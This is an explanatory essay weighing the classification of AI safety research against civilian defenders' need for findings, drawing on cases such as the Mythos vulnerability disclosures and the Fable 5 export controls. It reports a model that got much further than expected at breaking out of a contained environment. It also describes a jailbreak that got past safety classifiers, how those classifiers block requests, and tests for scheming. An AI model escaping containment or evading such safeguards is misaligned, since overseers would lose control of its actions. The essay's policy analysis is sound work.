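# Classifying AI Safety Research: What Secrecy Protects and What It Costs Civilian Defenders

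## What classification is and which AI safety research it could cover

When a government classifies information, it legally marks it as secret. In the United States, people may see a classified document only if they need it for their work and hold a security clearance, which is official permission to see secrets, given after a background check. AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some security authors and officials want the state to keep parts of that research secret, especially results showing that a model can do something dangerous. Their critics answer that most of the people who would use such results to protect software, hospitals and power grids work outside the security agencies and have no clearance.

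In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide whom to tell about a discovery of this sort. Its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being hard to break into, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine.

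According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, the company reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers, who fixed it. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations so that they could search their own code for flaws. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. Anthropic published technical details of some repaired flaws. For many unrepaired ones, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets it prove later what it knew in April without revealing the details now.

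According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, which is a reason to keep the list of recipients short. The argument for a longer list is that somebody has to repair the flaws. In a May follow-up, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse). The maintainers had so far patched 75, and some had asked the company to slow down.

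In June a US official confirmed that a Mythos model had found holes in the government's classified systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and electronic spying, had told a hearing that the tool got into almost all of them "not in weeks but in hours". Keeping the details of these holes secret does civilians little harm, because a volunteer programmer can't fix a secret government network. Secrecy is harder to justify for OpenBSD, where the volunteer needs the same details that would help an attacker.

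### The rules of Executive Order 13526

American presidents set the general rules of classification by executive order. The governing order is *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which President Obama signed on December 29, 2009. It puts four conditions on any decision to classify. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must belong to one of eight listed categories. And the official must judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The second condition leaves much private research outside the order. The best-known exception is nuclear weapons data, which are "born secret" under a separate statute.

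Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Only those adjectives separate the three levels, so the choice depends heavily on the official's judgment. But the order requires an official in significant doubt about the level to choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about whether to classify at all to leave the information unclassified.

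Four of the eight categories could plausibly cover AI research: cryptology; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure; and weapons of mass destruction. A test showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon would fit the weapons category, and a flaw in the control software of power stations would fit the infrastructure category. The order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

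The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with a written delegation may make the initial decision to classify information. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarizes classified material must carry its marking into the new document, and needs no classifying authority to do so. If a cleared scientist uses a secret test result in a safety paper, the paper is therefore secret at least in part. The order limits this effect by requiring authors to mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, to put a small secret portion in a separate addendum. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something the separate facts do not. A table of many models' scores on harmful tasks might qualify.

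To read classified information, a person needs a favorable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Few volunteer maintainers of open-source software would meet all three conditions, and many live outside the United States. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible, either to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland. But agencies must keep both the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum, and the information stays classified after disclosure. This exception could work for warning one company, but it is poorly suited to a flaw that thousands of organizations have to repair.

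An official who classifies information must set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. If the official cannot identify an earlier one, the default is 10 years, extendable to 25. The software industry's convention, as Anthropic describes it, is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The order does not prevent an official from naming "release of a patch" as the event, but the official would have to think of doing so. A leak does not automatically declassify information. People with lawful access may challenge a marking they think improper. Outsiders may request a review, but that is of little use to a hospital's security chief who doesn't know the document exists.

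### Company secrets, export controls and unpublished reports

Much of what people loosely call "classified" AI research is secret in some other way, or not secret at all.

Companies decide for themselves what to keep confidential, and they enforce those decisions through contracts and employment rules. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, describe Anthropic's plan at the time for its reports on dangerous abilities. The company would give staff a redacted summary and a subset of them a fuller version, notify the government if a model needed stronger protections, and publish key findings when it deployed the model. A company can change such a plan whenever it likes, and it can brief a foreign volunteer without anyone's permission. The details that Anthropic withheld in April were confidential in this sense.

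Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreigners, including foreign nationals inside the United States, whose access lawyers call a "deemed export". On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics about its concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government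 lifted the controls on June 30.

The directive barred only foreign nationals, so an American without a clearance could lawfully have used Fable that week if it had been running. Classification shuts out uncleared Americans as well as foreigners. Under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations on *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024), the export rules also do not apply to fundamental research intended for publication. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a university forfeits this exclusion if it lets a sponsor approve publications or bar foreign participants. Classified information, by contrast, legally remains classified even after it leaks.

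Governments can also ask companies to restrict access to a model without classifying anything or imposing export controls. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

An agency may also hold an unclassified report without publishing it, but its legal grounds for withholding the report are then different. The Freedom of Information Act lets people demand government records, and its first exemption covers only information properly classified under an executive order, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains. To refuse a request for an unclassified test report, an agency must find another exemption. Agencies can also take a middle course and mark information as "controlled", which restricts its handling without classifying it. Pistillo and Stix note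 that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 already provided for both unclassified model tests by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, and classified tests by other agencies. When the government publishes no results, outsiders cannot tell which kind it is holding. The same problem affects testing under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

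### Five kinds of safety knowledge

"AI safety research" is too broad a category for a single decision about secrecy, because it covers at least five kinds of knowledge, and each would give an attacker something different.

Capability findings are results about what a model can do. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. An attacker learns from this result that such attacks are possible. The OpenBSD flaw, a harmful discovery made with the model, is also a capability finding, but an attacker could have used it immediately until it was repaired. Arguments about "dangerous-capability findings" often conflate results that show an attack is possible with results an attacker can use directly.

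Pistillo and Stix propose that companies report capability findings much earlier than they do now. They break a dangerous ability into precursors. For example, before a model can scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals its developers do not share, it must be able to reason about the fact that others can affect it. Companies would tell a government AI safety institute as soon as an internal test revealed a precursor. The institute would protect the report more tightly as the findings approached an agreed red line, marking it "controlled" or, if necessary, classifying it. Pistillo and Stix want early warning partly to give researchers time to build safety measures, but a classified warning would reach only researchers with clearances.

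Another kind is methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. A model often does far better with the right instructions and surrounding software than when a user simply asks. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic and its partners used a program that helps the model map a codebase, send copies of itself to scan the parts, and sort the results. By May, Anthropic was offering this program to qualifying customers' security teams on request, and its partner Cisco had published the specification of a similar system for anyone to use. This kind also includes jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) outlines a severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic has begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how easily an outsider could obtain the technique, so a jailbreak scores as less severe while few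 people know it.

Safeguard designs describe how a developer stops a model from giving harmful help. Anthropic published the outline of its design for Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous hacking tasks. Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only harmless material. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more routine programming work.

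An alignment technique is a method for making a model pursue the aims its developers intend. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Interpretability tools let researchers study a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. With Anthropic's "natural language autoencoders", for example, researchers train Claude to translate its internal activity, which consists of numbers, into readable text. Neither the training method nor the translation tool gives anyone a direct means of attack, as an unpatched flaw does, so a case for classifying them has to rest on some less direct harm.

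Model weights and training secrets are separate from all of this. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. Training secrets are unpublished methods that make a model more capable or cheaper to build. People who agree on little else want both protected. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes a Trump administration memo that directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. Barnett and Scher (2025) want the world to build the means to halt frontier AI development, and in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* they also ask how developers can secure their weights and, separately, their algorithmic secrets. The boundary between training secrets and safety research is not exact, since an alignment technique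 is itself a way of training a model. Still, a company can keep its weights secret and publish its safety findings, and several do roughly that.

### Who the civilian defenders are

Civilian defenders are the people outside the security agencies who protect systems or the public. They need different parts of a finding.

Software maintainers need nearly all the details of a flaw, including the faulty code and preferably a demonstration of the attack, so that they can reproduce the problem and write a patch. This took two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Security staff at a hospital or water utility need only the patch and a reason to install it immediately instead of waiting for next month's maintenance window. If there is no patch yet, they can tighten default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep fuller logs. Anthropic recommends these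 measures because they do not depend on any single patch arriving in time.

AI developers want the method. Once Anthropic had the Amazon technique, it could train a classifier against it, and a rival developer with the same information could check whether the prompt works on its own model. Academics would try to reproduce the result, find out how far it generalizes and build public tests from it, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two recent academic benchmarks of how well models write working attacks. Biosecurity and public health workers would have the most use for a finding that a model can help make a pathogen. They could adjust how synthetic DNA orders are screened, decide what to look for in disease surveillance and review which vaccines and drugs to stock. For most of that work, they would need to know the type of agent but not the recipe.

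Defenders can also lose a tool when the government restricts a model. The Associated Press reported that during the June suspension, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive capabilities "without a good reason". They also wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and many of them said they regularly used other models for security audits. A maintainer who is never told about a flaw has no such substitute and would have to find the flaw again.

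## The case for keeping dangerous findings and methods secret

Most advocates of secrecy worry more about the Chinese state than about terrorists and criminals. The best-known version of their argument is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, by about 2027. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that the methods for building AGI deserve the same protection as the blueprints of a stealth bomber, and that the companies were guarding them like ordinary office software.

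Aschenbrenner and the writers who followed him wrote mainly about how to build AI. The case for also keeping safety findings secret extends their reasoning and has five premises.

| Premise | Tested in |
|---|---|
| A dangerous finding is a map: whoever reads how a system fails learns where to attack it. | "Whether alignment and interpretability methods help attackers"; "Whether AI safeguards are stronger hidden or openly tested" |
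| Some harms have no fix, so warning the defenders does not make up for informing the attackers. | "Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published finding" |
| Nobody can take back a publication. | "The case for graded and delayed disclosure" |
| A country with a lead in AI has time to make AI safe. | "What secrecy does to the quality of safety research" |
| Open research subsidizes rivals, who get the results without paying for them. | "Whether secrecy keeps findings from rivals" |

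Advocates of secrecy conclude that only people the state has vetted should see dangerous findings and the methods behind advanced models. Someone who fears terrorists can reach this conclusion without the claims about leads and subsidies, which matter only against a rival that is building advanced AI itself.

### Maps, missing remedies and second thoughts

The comparison with a map fits a usable flaw, like the one in OpenBSD, much better than it fits a model's score on a hacking test. Even a summary may be unsafe to share. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs US officials on AI, point out that one expert can explain a training method to another in ten minutes and save the listener billions of dollars and months of experiments. If some dangerous findings can be explained that briefly, publishing the gist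 and withholding the details protects very little.

Publicizing a danger makes most sense when the people warned can act on it. A maintainer can patch a program in weeks, but a vaccine against a new pathogen usually takes far longer. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against, so they are pessimistic about plans to stay ahead of attackers by investing heavily in defensive technology.

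Dan Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. In a commentary on that paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), he argues that powerful states can deter one another but cannot reliably deter a terrorist group, so they have to keep the means of attack out of its hands. He uses this point to argue for tracking AI chips, but it applies at least as well to a recipe for a pathogen.

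This is probably the best part of the case for secrecy, and it is quite narrow. It supports hiding the recipe much more strongly than hiding the fact that a model can help make a certain type of agent, and that fact is most of what public health workers need to know. An advocate of secrecy can still answer that a terrorist could learn from that fact alone which model to try.

Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because a government can release a secret later but cannot recall a published paper. Edouard Harris made this argument about model weights in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, so if an openly released model later proves dangerous, "all you can do is just take the damage." But in 2024, well before Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department's telecommunications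 agency, NTIA, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting open weights, though it wanted to preserve the option for future models.

The fact that publication can't be undone is mainly a reason to delay it. If somebody can patch a flaw, waiting 90 days to publish may do as much good as classifying the flaw for ten years. Advocates of ten years of secrecy also have to argue that no remedy is coming.

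### The lead over China

Aschenbrenner's own argument is mostly about the American lead. He estimated that better methods make AI training roughly three times as efficient every year. A company whose methods are two years ahead of its rival's can therefore get the same result with about a tenth of the computing power, and one four years ahead needs only about a hundredth. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret, so he thought getting those methods would help China as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in its computing power. He thought US export controls on Nvidia chips, by contrast, had raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He saw no sense in imposing such expensive controls on chips while researchers gave away the methods at parties in San Francisco.

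He thinks the lead matters for safety because he expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can do AI research, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. A country one or two years ahead at that point could spend an extra six months on alignment research, while a country only one or two months ahead would risk being overtaken if it did the same. By this reasoning, a lab that keeps its training methods secret contributes to safety even if nobody there studies the subject.

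But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and secrecy does not ensure that. Barnett and Scher are at least as worried as Aschenbrenner about losing control of AI, yet they reject a US government race to build it. They rate such a project as low-risk for misuse, since it would limit who gets the technology, but high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule.

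Aschenbrenner's historical evidence is a measurement that the physicist Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish. In 1940 Fermi found that graphite looked usable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that a chain reaction can continue. His colleague Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper before reluctantly agreeing. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, mismeasured the same property and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. With no published American result to correct the error, the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner, who draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, believes this mistake doomed the German effort.

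If Rhodes is right, withholding one number mattered a great deal, but Szilard and Fermi were also lucky. Bothe made the same measurement independently, and Fermi's silence would have gained nothing if Bothe had got it right. The number was also a step toward building something, so it resembles a secret about how to train a model more than a finding about how a system fails.

Aschenbrenner thinks American labs could keep such secrets, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to carry out a given breakthrough. He points to quantitative trading firms, whose employees keep quiet even though an hour's conversation could give a competitor the firm's whole advantage. But trading firms mostly have to worry about competitors poaching their staff, while AI labs, by his own account, would face an intelligence service with billions of dollars and a strong motive to spend them.

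Harris and Harris write that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that the US should assume it knows all their algorithmic secrets. Much of their evidence is the judgment of unnamed former officials and lab employees. There are also public cases, including a Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of copying source code into Apple's Notes application, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them. That case shows how easily an insider can get around a good security team, but it doesn't show that China has all the labs' secrets.

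If Harris and Harris are right, classifying a lab's safety results before securing the lab would keep the results from American academics and software maintainers but not from Chinese intelligence. Harris and Harris see part of this problem. They want the labs secured first, and they say past theft is a bad reason to keep leaking.

The claim that openness helps rivals is more convincing for publication than for theft, since a rival can read a published paper for free. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) warns that sharing powerful models freely with Chinese labs and military bodies would undercut the effort to limit China's access to American AI. American labs can also benefit from Chinese openness. The Chinese company DeepSeek published techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, made its use of computing power more than ten times as efficient. Harris and Harris are pleased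 that American labs could use these techniques, but they do not want American labs to share theirs in return.

### What each proposal would make secret

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Harris and Harris cite the congressional commission's call as part of a growing demand for the government to secure AI research, but the commission asked for speed. It lists two specific measures: long-term contracts and money for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a top-priority defense rating for the supplies they need. Neither would classify research or restrict publication. The closest thing to a secrecy measure in its technology recommendations is a proposal to bar China-based investors from board seats and information rights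 in strategic industries. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnership between government and business.

Schmidt had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which dealt with the protection of technology in its 2021 final report. The commission mainly recommended stronger export controls, closer screening of foreign investment and better protection of university research against theft. These measures are meant to keep technology from foreign governments while leaving American researchers free to read one another's work.

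*Superintelligence Strategy* asks for secrecy about model weights. The Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper, in the AI Safety Newsletter, says developers must guard weights "like classified intelligence", which refers to the level of protection rather than a legal marking. Hendrycks would concentrate on stopping terrorists and insiders. He considers security that could stop a superpower extremely hard to achieve and much less important, because the paper's main idea is that states will hold back from a dash for superintelligence if rivals can sabotage it. This requires rivals to be able to see what is going on. Barnett and Scher point out that security must therefore keep models from terrorists while still being weak enough for governments to watch each other's projects. An effective ban on sharing information with China would work against this plan.

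Gladstone's first report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), went further in proposing limits on publication. The company wrote it under a $250,000 State Department contract. The report sets out five lines of effort, which include interim safeguards, a licensing agency and direct federal funding for safety research, including alignment. Its executive summary does not propose keeping that research secret. According to TIME, which obtained the full 247 pages, the report also recommends that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for violators.

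The plan also suggests that the new agency explore blocking papers that make AI algorithms more efficient. The rationale is that chip controls work only while advanced AI needs a lot of chips. If published research keeps reducing that number, a government could eventually lose control over who builds dangerous models. Blocking these papers would restrict science, but the target is research that makes AI cheaper to build, not research that makes it safer. The proposal was not government policy, and the State Department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult.

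Aschenbrenner would keep the whole lab's work secret, not just particular papers. He wants all research staff to work in a SCIF, a room built to prevent eavesdropping on classified work. They would need clearances, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave, and managers would limit what each team knows about the others' work. He does not single out safety research, but "all research personnel" includes the people working on alignment, so their results would be secret by default, like the training secrets, until someone decided to release them. The proposals in the 2025 Gladstone report would have much the same effect. Harris and Harris would require security clearances for everyone on a national superintelligence project and move research to new sites far from cities.

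Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, asks for classification outright. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would divide models into three tiers:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be transparent and run safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy about weights and new algorithms.
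- For high-risk models, a new classification system would treat the models "and the methods to build them" as state secrets, and staff would need clearances.

A task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would decide what to keep secret. Its criteria would include how well a model can plan and whether it preserves its goals when someone tries to change them.

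Arnold doesn't say whether "the methods to build them" include alignment techniques, but these are training methods and would be hard to leave out. A test of whether a model preserves its goals under pressure is also safety research, yet under his scheme a worrying result could move the model into the tier where everything about building it is secret. Researchers elsewhere would then lose access to the details in the cases that most worried the testers. Arnold could avoid this by adding an explicit exemption for safety results. A separate problem is whether the government may lawfully classify research it neither owns nor funded.

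Secrecy has since gone from a proposal in essays to government practice. The White House has withheld its framework for testing frontier models, and the NSA has asked AI companies to pause cryptography research.

### What the advocates concede

Aschenbrenner, who advocates secrecy, accepts that strict security slows research, and he uses a slowdown of 10% as his example. He wants every lab to adopt strict security, because a lab that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. He argues that the country would be better off advancing at 90% of its speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with rivals stealing everything. This is a sensible answer to a collective problem if the real slowdown is near 10% and the security measures work, but he measured neither. He also admits that the government's security record is imperfect, and his list of what spies have stolen includes 22 million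 security clearance files from the US government.

Harris and Harris expect staffing to be the larger problem. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading American labs were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion are Chinese nationals. Some of the most capable might fail the vetting, which Harris and Harris call a direct trade-off between security and depth of talent. They consider the ordinary Top Secret clearance process too slow and would use a better one for this purpose. They would also expand a program that lets US national laboratories hire foreigners. They want easier tools for working in secure settings too, because excessive security could itself make a lab lose to China. Hendrycks sees the same staffing problem as a reason not to start a national project at all.

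Restricting publication also raises doubts. Gladstone conceded in its 2024 plan, according to TIME, that blocking papers on efficiency might hurt the American AI industry and prove unworkable. Edouard Harris told the magazine that open source is "overall massively positive for the world" and that Gladstone had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives to restricting it. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked whether developers of open models would simply move to Europe. Arnold has written extensively about the harm of excessive government secrecy. He wants transparency as well but thinks it cannot stop a foreign spy.

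Nearly all these drawbacks affect the labs and American competitiveness. The advocates say much less about software maintainers or hospitals that never hear of a danger. Harris and Harris do mention, in a footnote, an unpublished finding that outsiders could have used. A frontier lab tested whether its leading model could break out of a contained software environment, and the model got much further than any of the lab's researchers expected. Other developers who relied on contained environments missed a useful warning, even though no government had classified it.

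## The case for open safety research

The claim that open research helps a rival predates AI companies. In 1982 Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the Soviet Union's network of agents to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" for American formulas, patents and know-how. That summer the Defense Department stopped scientists from presenting almost 100 unclassified papers at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego, because Soviet scientists were attending and some of the work might have had military uses (described in a news report of the time, *Discussion Called Key to Technological Lead*).

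The department was also helping to pay for a study of whether such controls made sense. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the 19-member panel, which included a former director of the NSA and a former head of research at the Pentagon. All the members held or received security clearances, and intelligence officials gave them three secret briefings, so nobody could dismiss their conclusions on the grounds that they had not seen the evidence. The panel's instructions suggested artificial intelligence and cryptology as fields to examine.

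### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), usually called the Corson report, agreed with the officials that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that a significant part of this had damaged national security. But among the serious losses it examined, the panel found no documented case that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The Soviets gained more from buying equipment legally, spying, and trading illegally or through third countries.

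The panel called its alternative to secrecy "security by accomplishment". It argued that a country stays ahead by discovering and applying things faster than its rivals, so controls that slow its own scientists can do more harm than good. Under secrecy, fewer people check each result, researchers can't build on work they haven't seen, and the best students avoid restricted fields. The panel's main example was the transistor. American researchers shared their knowledge of it freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this openness with the country's later superiority in electronics and computers.

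The panel accepted that the Soviets would read American papers too. It thought the Soviets would gain less from them than the United States would, because American industry absorbed new technology faster, while Soviet weapons designers were conservative and worked in compartments isolated from Soviet scientists. This part of the argument is weaker for China, whose AI companies adopt new methods quickly and, like DeepSeek, publish some of their own.

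The panel's distinction between results and know-how may not carry over to AI either. The panel worried less about published findings than about the practical steps for making something. It thought people could rarely pass these on in writing or a brief conversation, so a visitor would have to learn them by working in the laboratory for a long time. If Harris and Harris are right about how quickly one expert can explain a training method to another, a short conversation can convey much of what the panel thought a visitor could learn only that way.

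The panel did not want everything published. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use (useful for both civilian and military purposes) and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
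- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on training more capable models would probably meet the conditions on speed and dual use. Much of it would fail the last condition, since Chinese labs do similar work. Most alignment research would also have trouble meeting the condition on near-term military advantage. For research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the National Academies panel would have let the government bar certain foreign nationals from a project and take 60 days to request changes to a manuscript. The government could not have required those changes.

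President Reagan turned part of this into policy on September 21, 1985, when he signed *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a directive usually called NSDD-189. It applies to federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Its products are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must consider doing so before awarding the grant. The agency may impose no other restrictions, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

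This rule makes officials either justify classifying a piece of research or leave it alone, without attaching vague conditions. The exception for statutes weakens the rule because it permits statutory export controls, which the panel had advised against using on borderline government-funded university research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned relieved academics that the directive and its cover memo contained a loophole. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) later cited the scholar Harold Relyea's view that the directive reflected the Corson report imperfectly.

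The directive is still in force. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes its premise, that open university research is a strategic advantage, as "under pressure" from concern about China. The directive also protects less AI research than its wording might suggest, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research, and companies now do most of the work on frontier models with their own money.

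### Civilian systems and outside critics

The Corson panel was mainly defending universities. Advocates of open AI safety research can add that civilians run most of the systems at risk and so have to protect them. The current administration accepts much of this. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that the private sector "contributes critical capabilities that the government does not possess". It repeats an earlier call for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would share intelligence about AI threats with the operators of critical infrastructure. It also promises to roll back over-classification that keeps experts from contributing to national security work.

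Civilians' need for a finding doesn't by itself justify giving it to everyone. An information-sharing center could warn a large power company without publishing anything. It would have more trouble reaching the volunteers who maintain OpenBSD, or a small hospital with one overworked security officer. The argument from civilian ownership is therefore strongest where the defenders are too numerous or too scattered to brief privately.

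Openness also brings in people who notice what the original researchers missed. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that small corporate safety teams cannot cover all the risks of a general-purpose model, while American universities have thousands of researchers who could help. Companies' terms of service prohibited much of that work, and over 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for legal protection. Companies also cited their internal tests as evidence of safety without releasing them in a form others could repeat. Classification would shut out the same researchers more completely than these company restrictions did.

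Klyman and colleagues respond to the worry that more testing creates more danger by arguing that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that without outside testing Americans won't know the flaws exist. This assumes that adversaries are good at finding flaws on their own, which is more plausible for a jailbreak that needs only a chat window than for a result that needs a lab's unreleased model. They also write that "security through obscurity has long been disproven", a claim rooted in Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if its design is public.

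In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, an independent organization that assesses AI risks, describes what it is like to assess AI companies from outside. For a report on whether companies might lose control of their models, METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months only a tiny group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and in one exercise an employee spent three weeks hiding his progress from his manager. Once METR could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

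### Public trust and the Kokotajlo and Ball proposal

The Corson panel also argued on political grounds that a government needs public trust to exercise authority effectively, and that secrecy erodes this trust. AI companies and the agencies that test their models ask for the same trust when they call a model safe but withhold the evidence. Critics have since made this complaint about the unpublished US testing framework.

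Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a remedy in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed. But they agreed that the public could not debate rules for AI while it had so little idea of what companies were building. They feared that companies might develop world-changing systems almost entirely in secret, known only to their own staff and perhaps a few senior officials. They proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

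- When a model in development first reaches a major new capability, as the company's own safety plan defines it, the company tells the public.
- Companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Companies publish their safety cases, which are written arguments for why a model will behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe, so that outside scientists can criticize them. No regulator has to approve them.
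- The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

Kokotajlo and Ball propose that labs announce new capabilities. Such an announcement might have given other developers the warning they missed when a frontier lab kept quiet about its model's progress in breaking out of a contained environment. It would also give rivals valuable information. The National Academies panel wrote that the most important fact about a technology is probably "its very existence", because other governments can invest confidently once one country has shown that something works. The panel thought that fact was usually impractical to hide. But a lab can hide what an unreleased model can do, at least for a while, so Kokotajlo and Ball are asking it to give up a real secret. They think informed public debate justifies doing so.

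Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since gone much further, recommending "total research transparency" in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. Under the plan, the public could see nearly all frontier AI research, including code and algorithms, and anyone could buy computing time to run experiments on the latest models.

The main reason for open safety research is the worry that a small, isolated team will end up deciding whether advanced AI is safe. The plan compares total transparency with having researchers work behind a physical security boundary while auditors send out redacted reports. The second option resembles what Aschenbrenner wants, except that the auditors would be both American and Chinese. In the second case, everyone outside would have to hope that the relatively few researchers inside noticed every flawed assumption in every safety case. Officials would have a similar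 problem under today's arrangements, because the only experts with the latest information would work for the companies the officials were trying to regulate.

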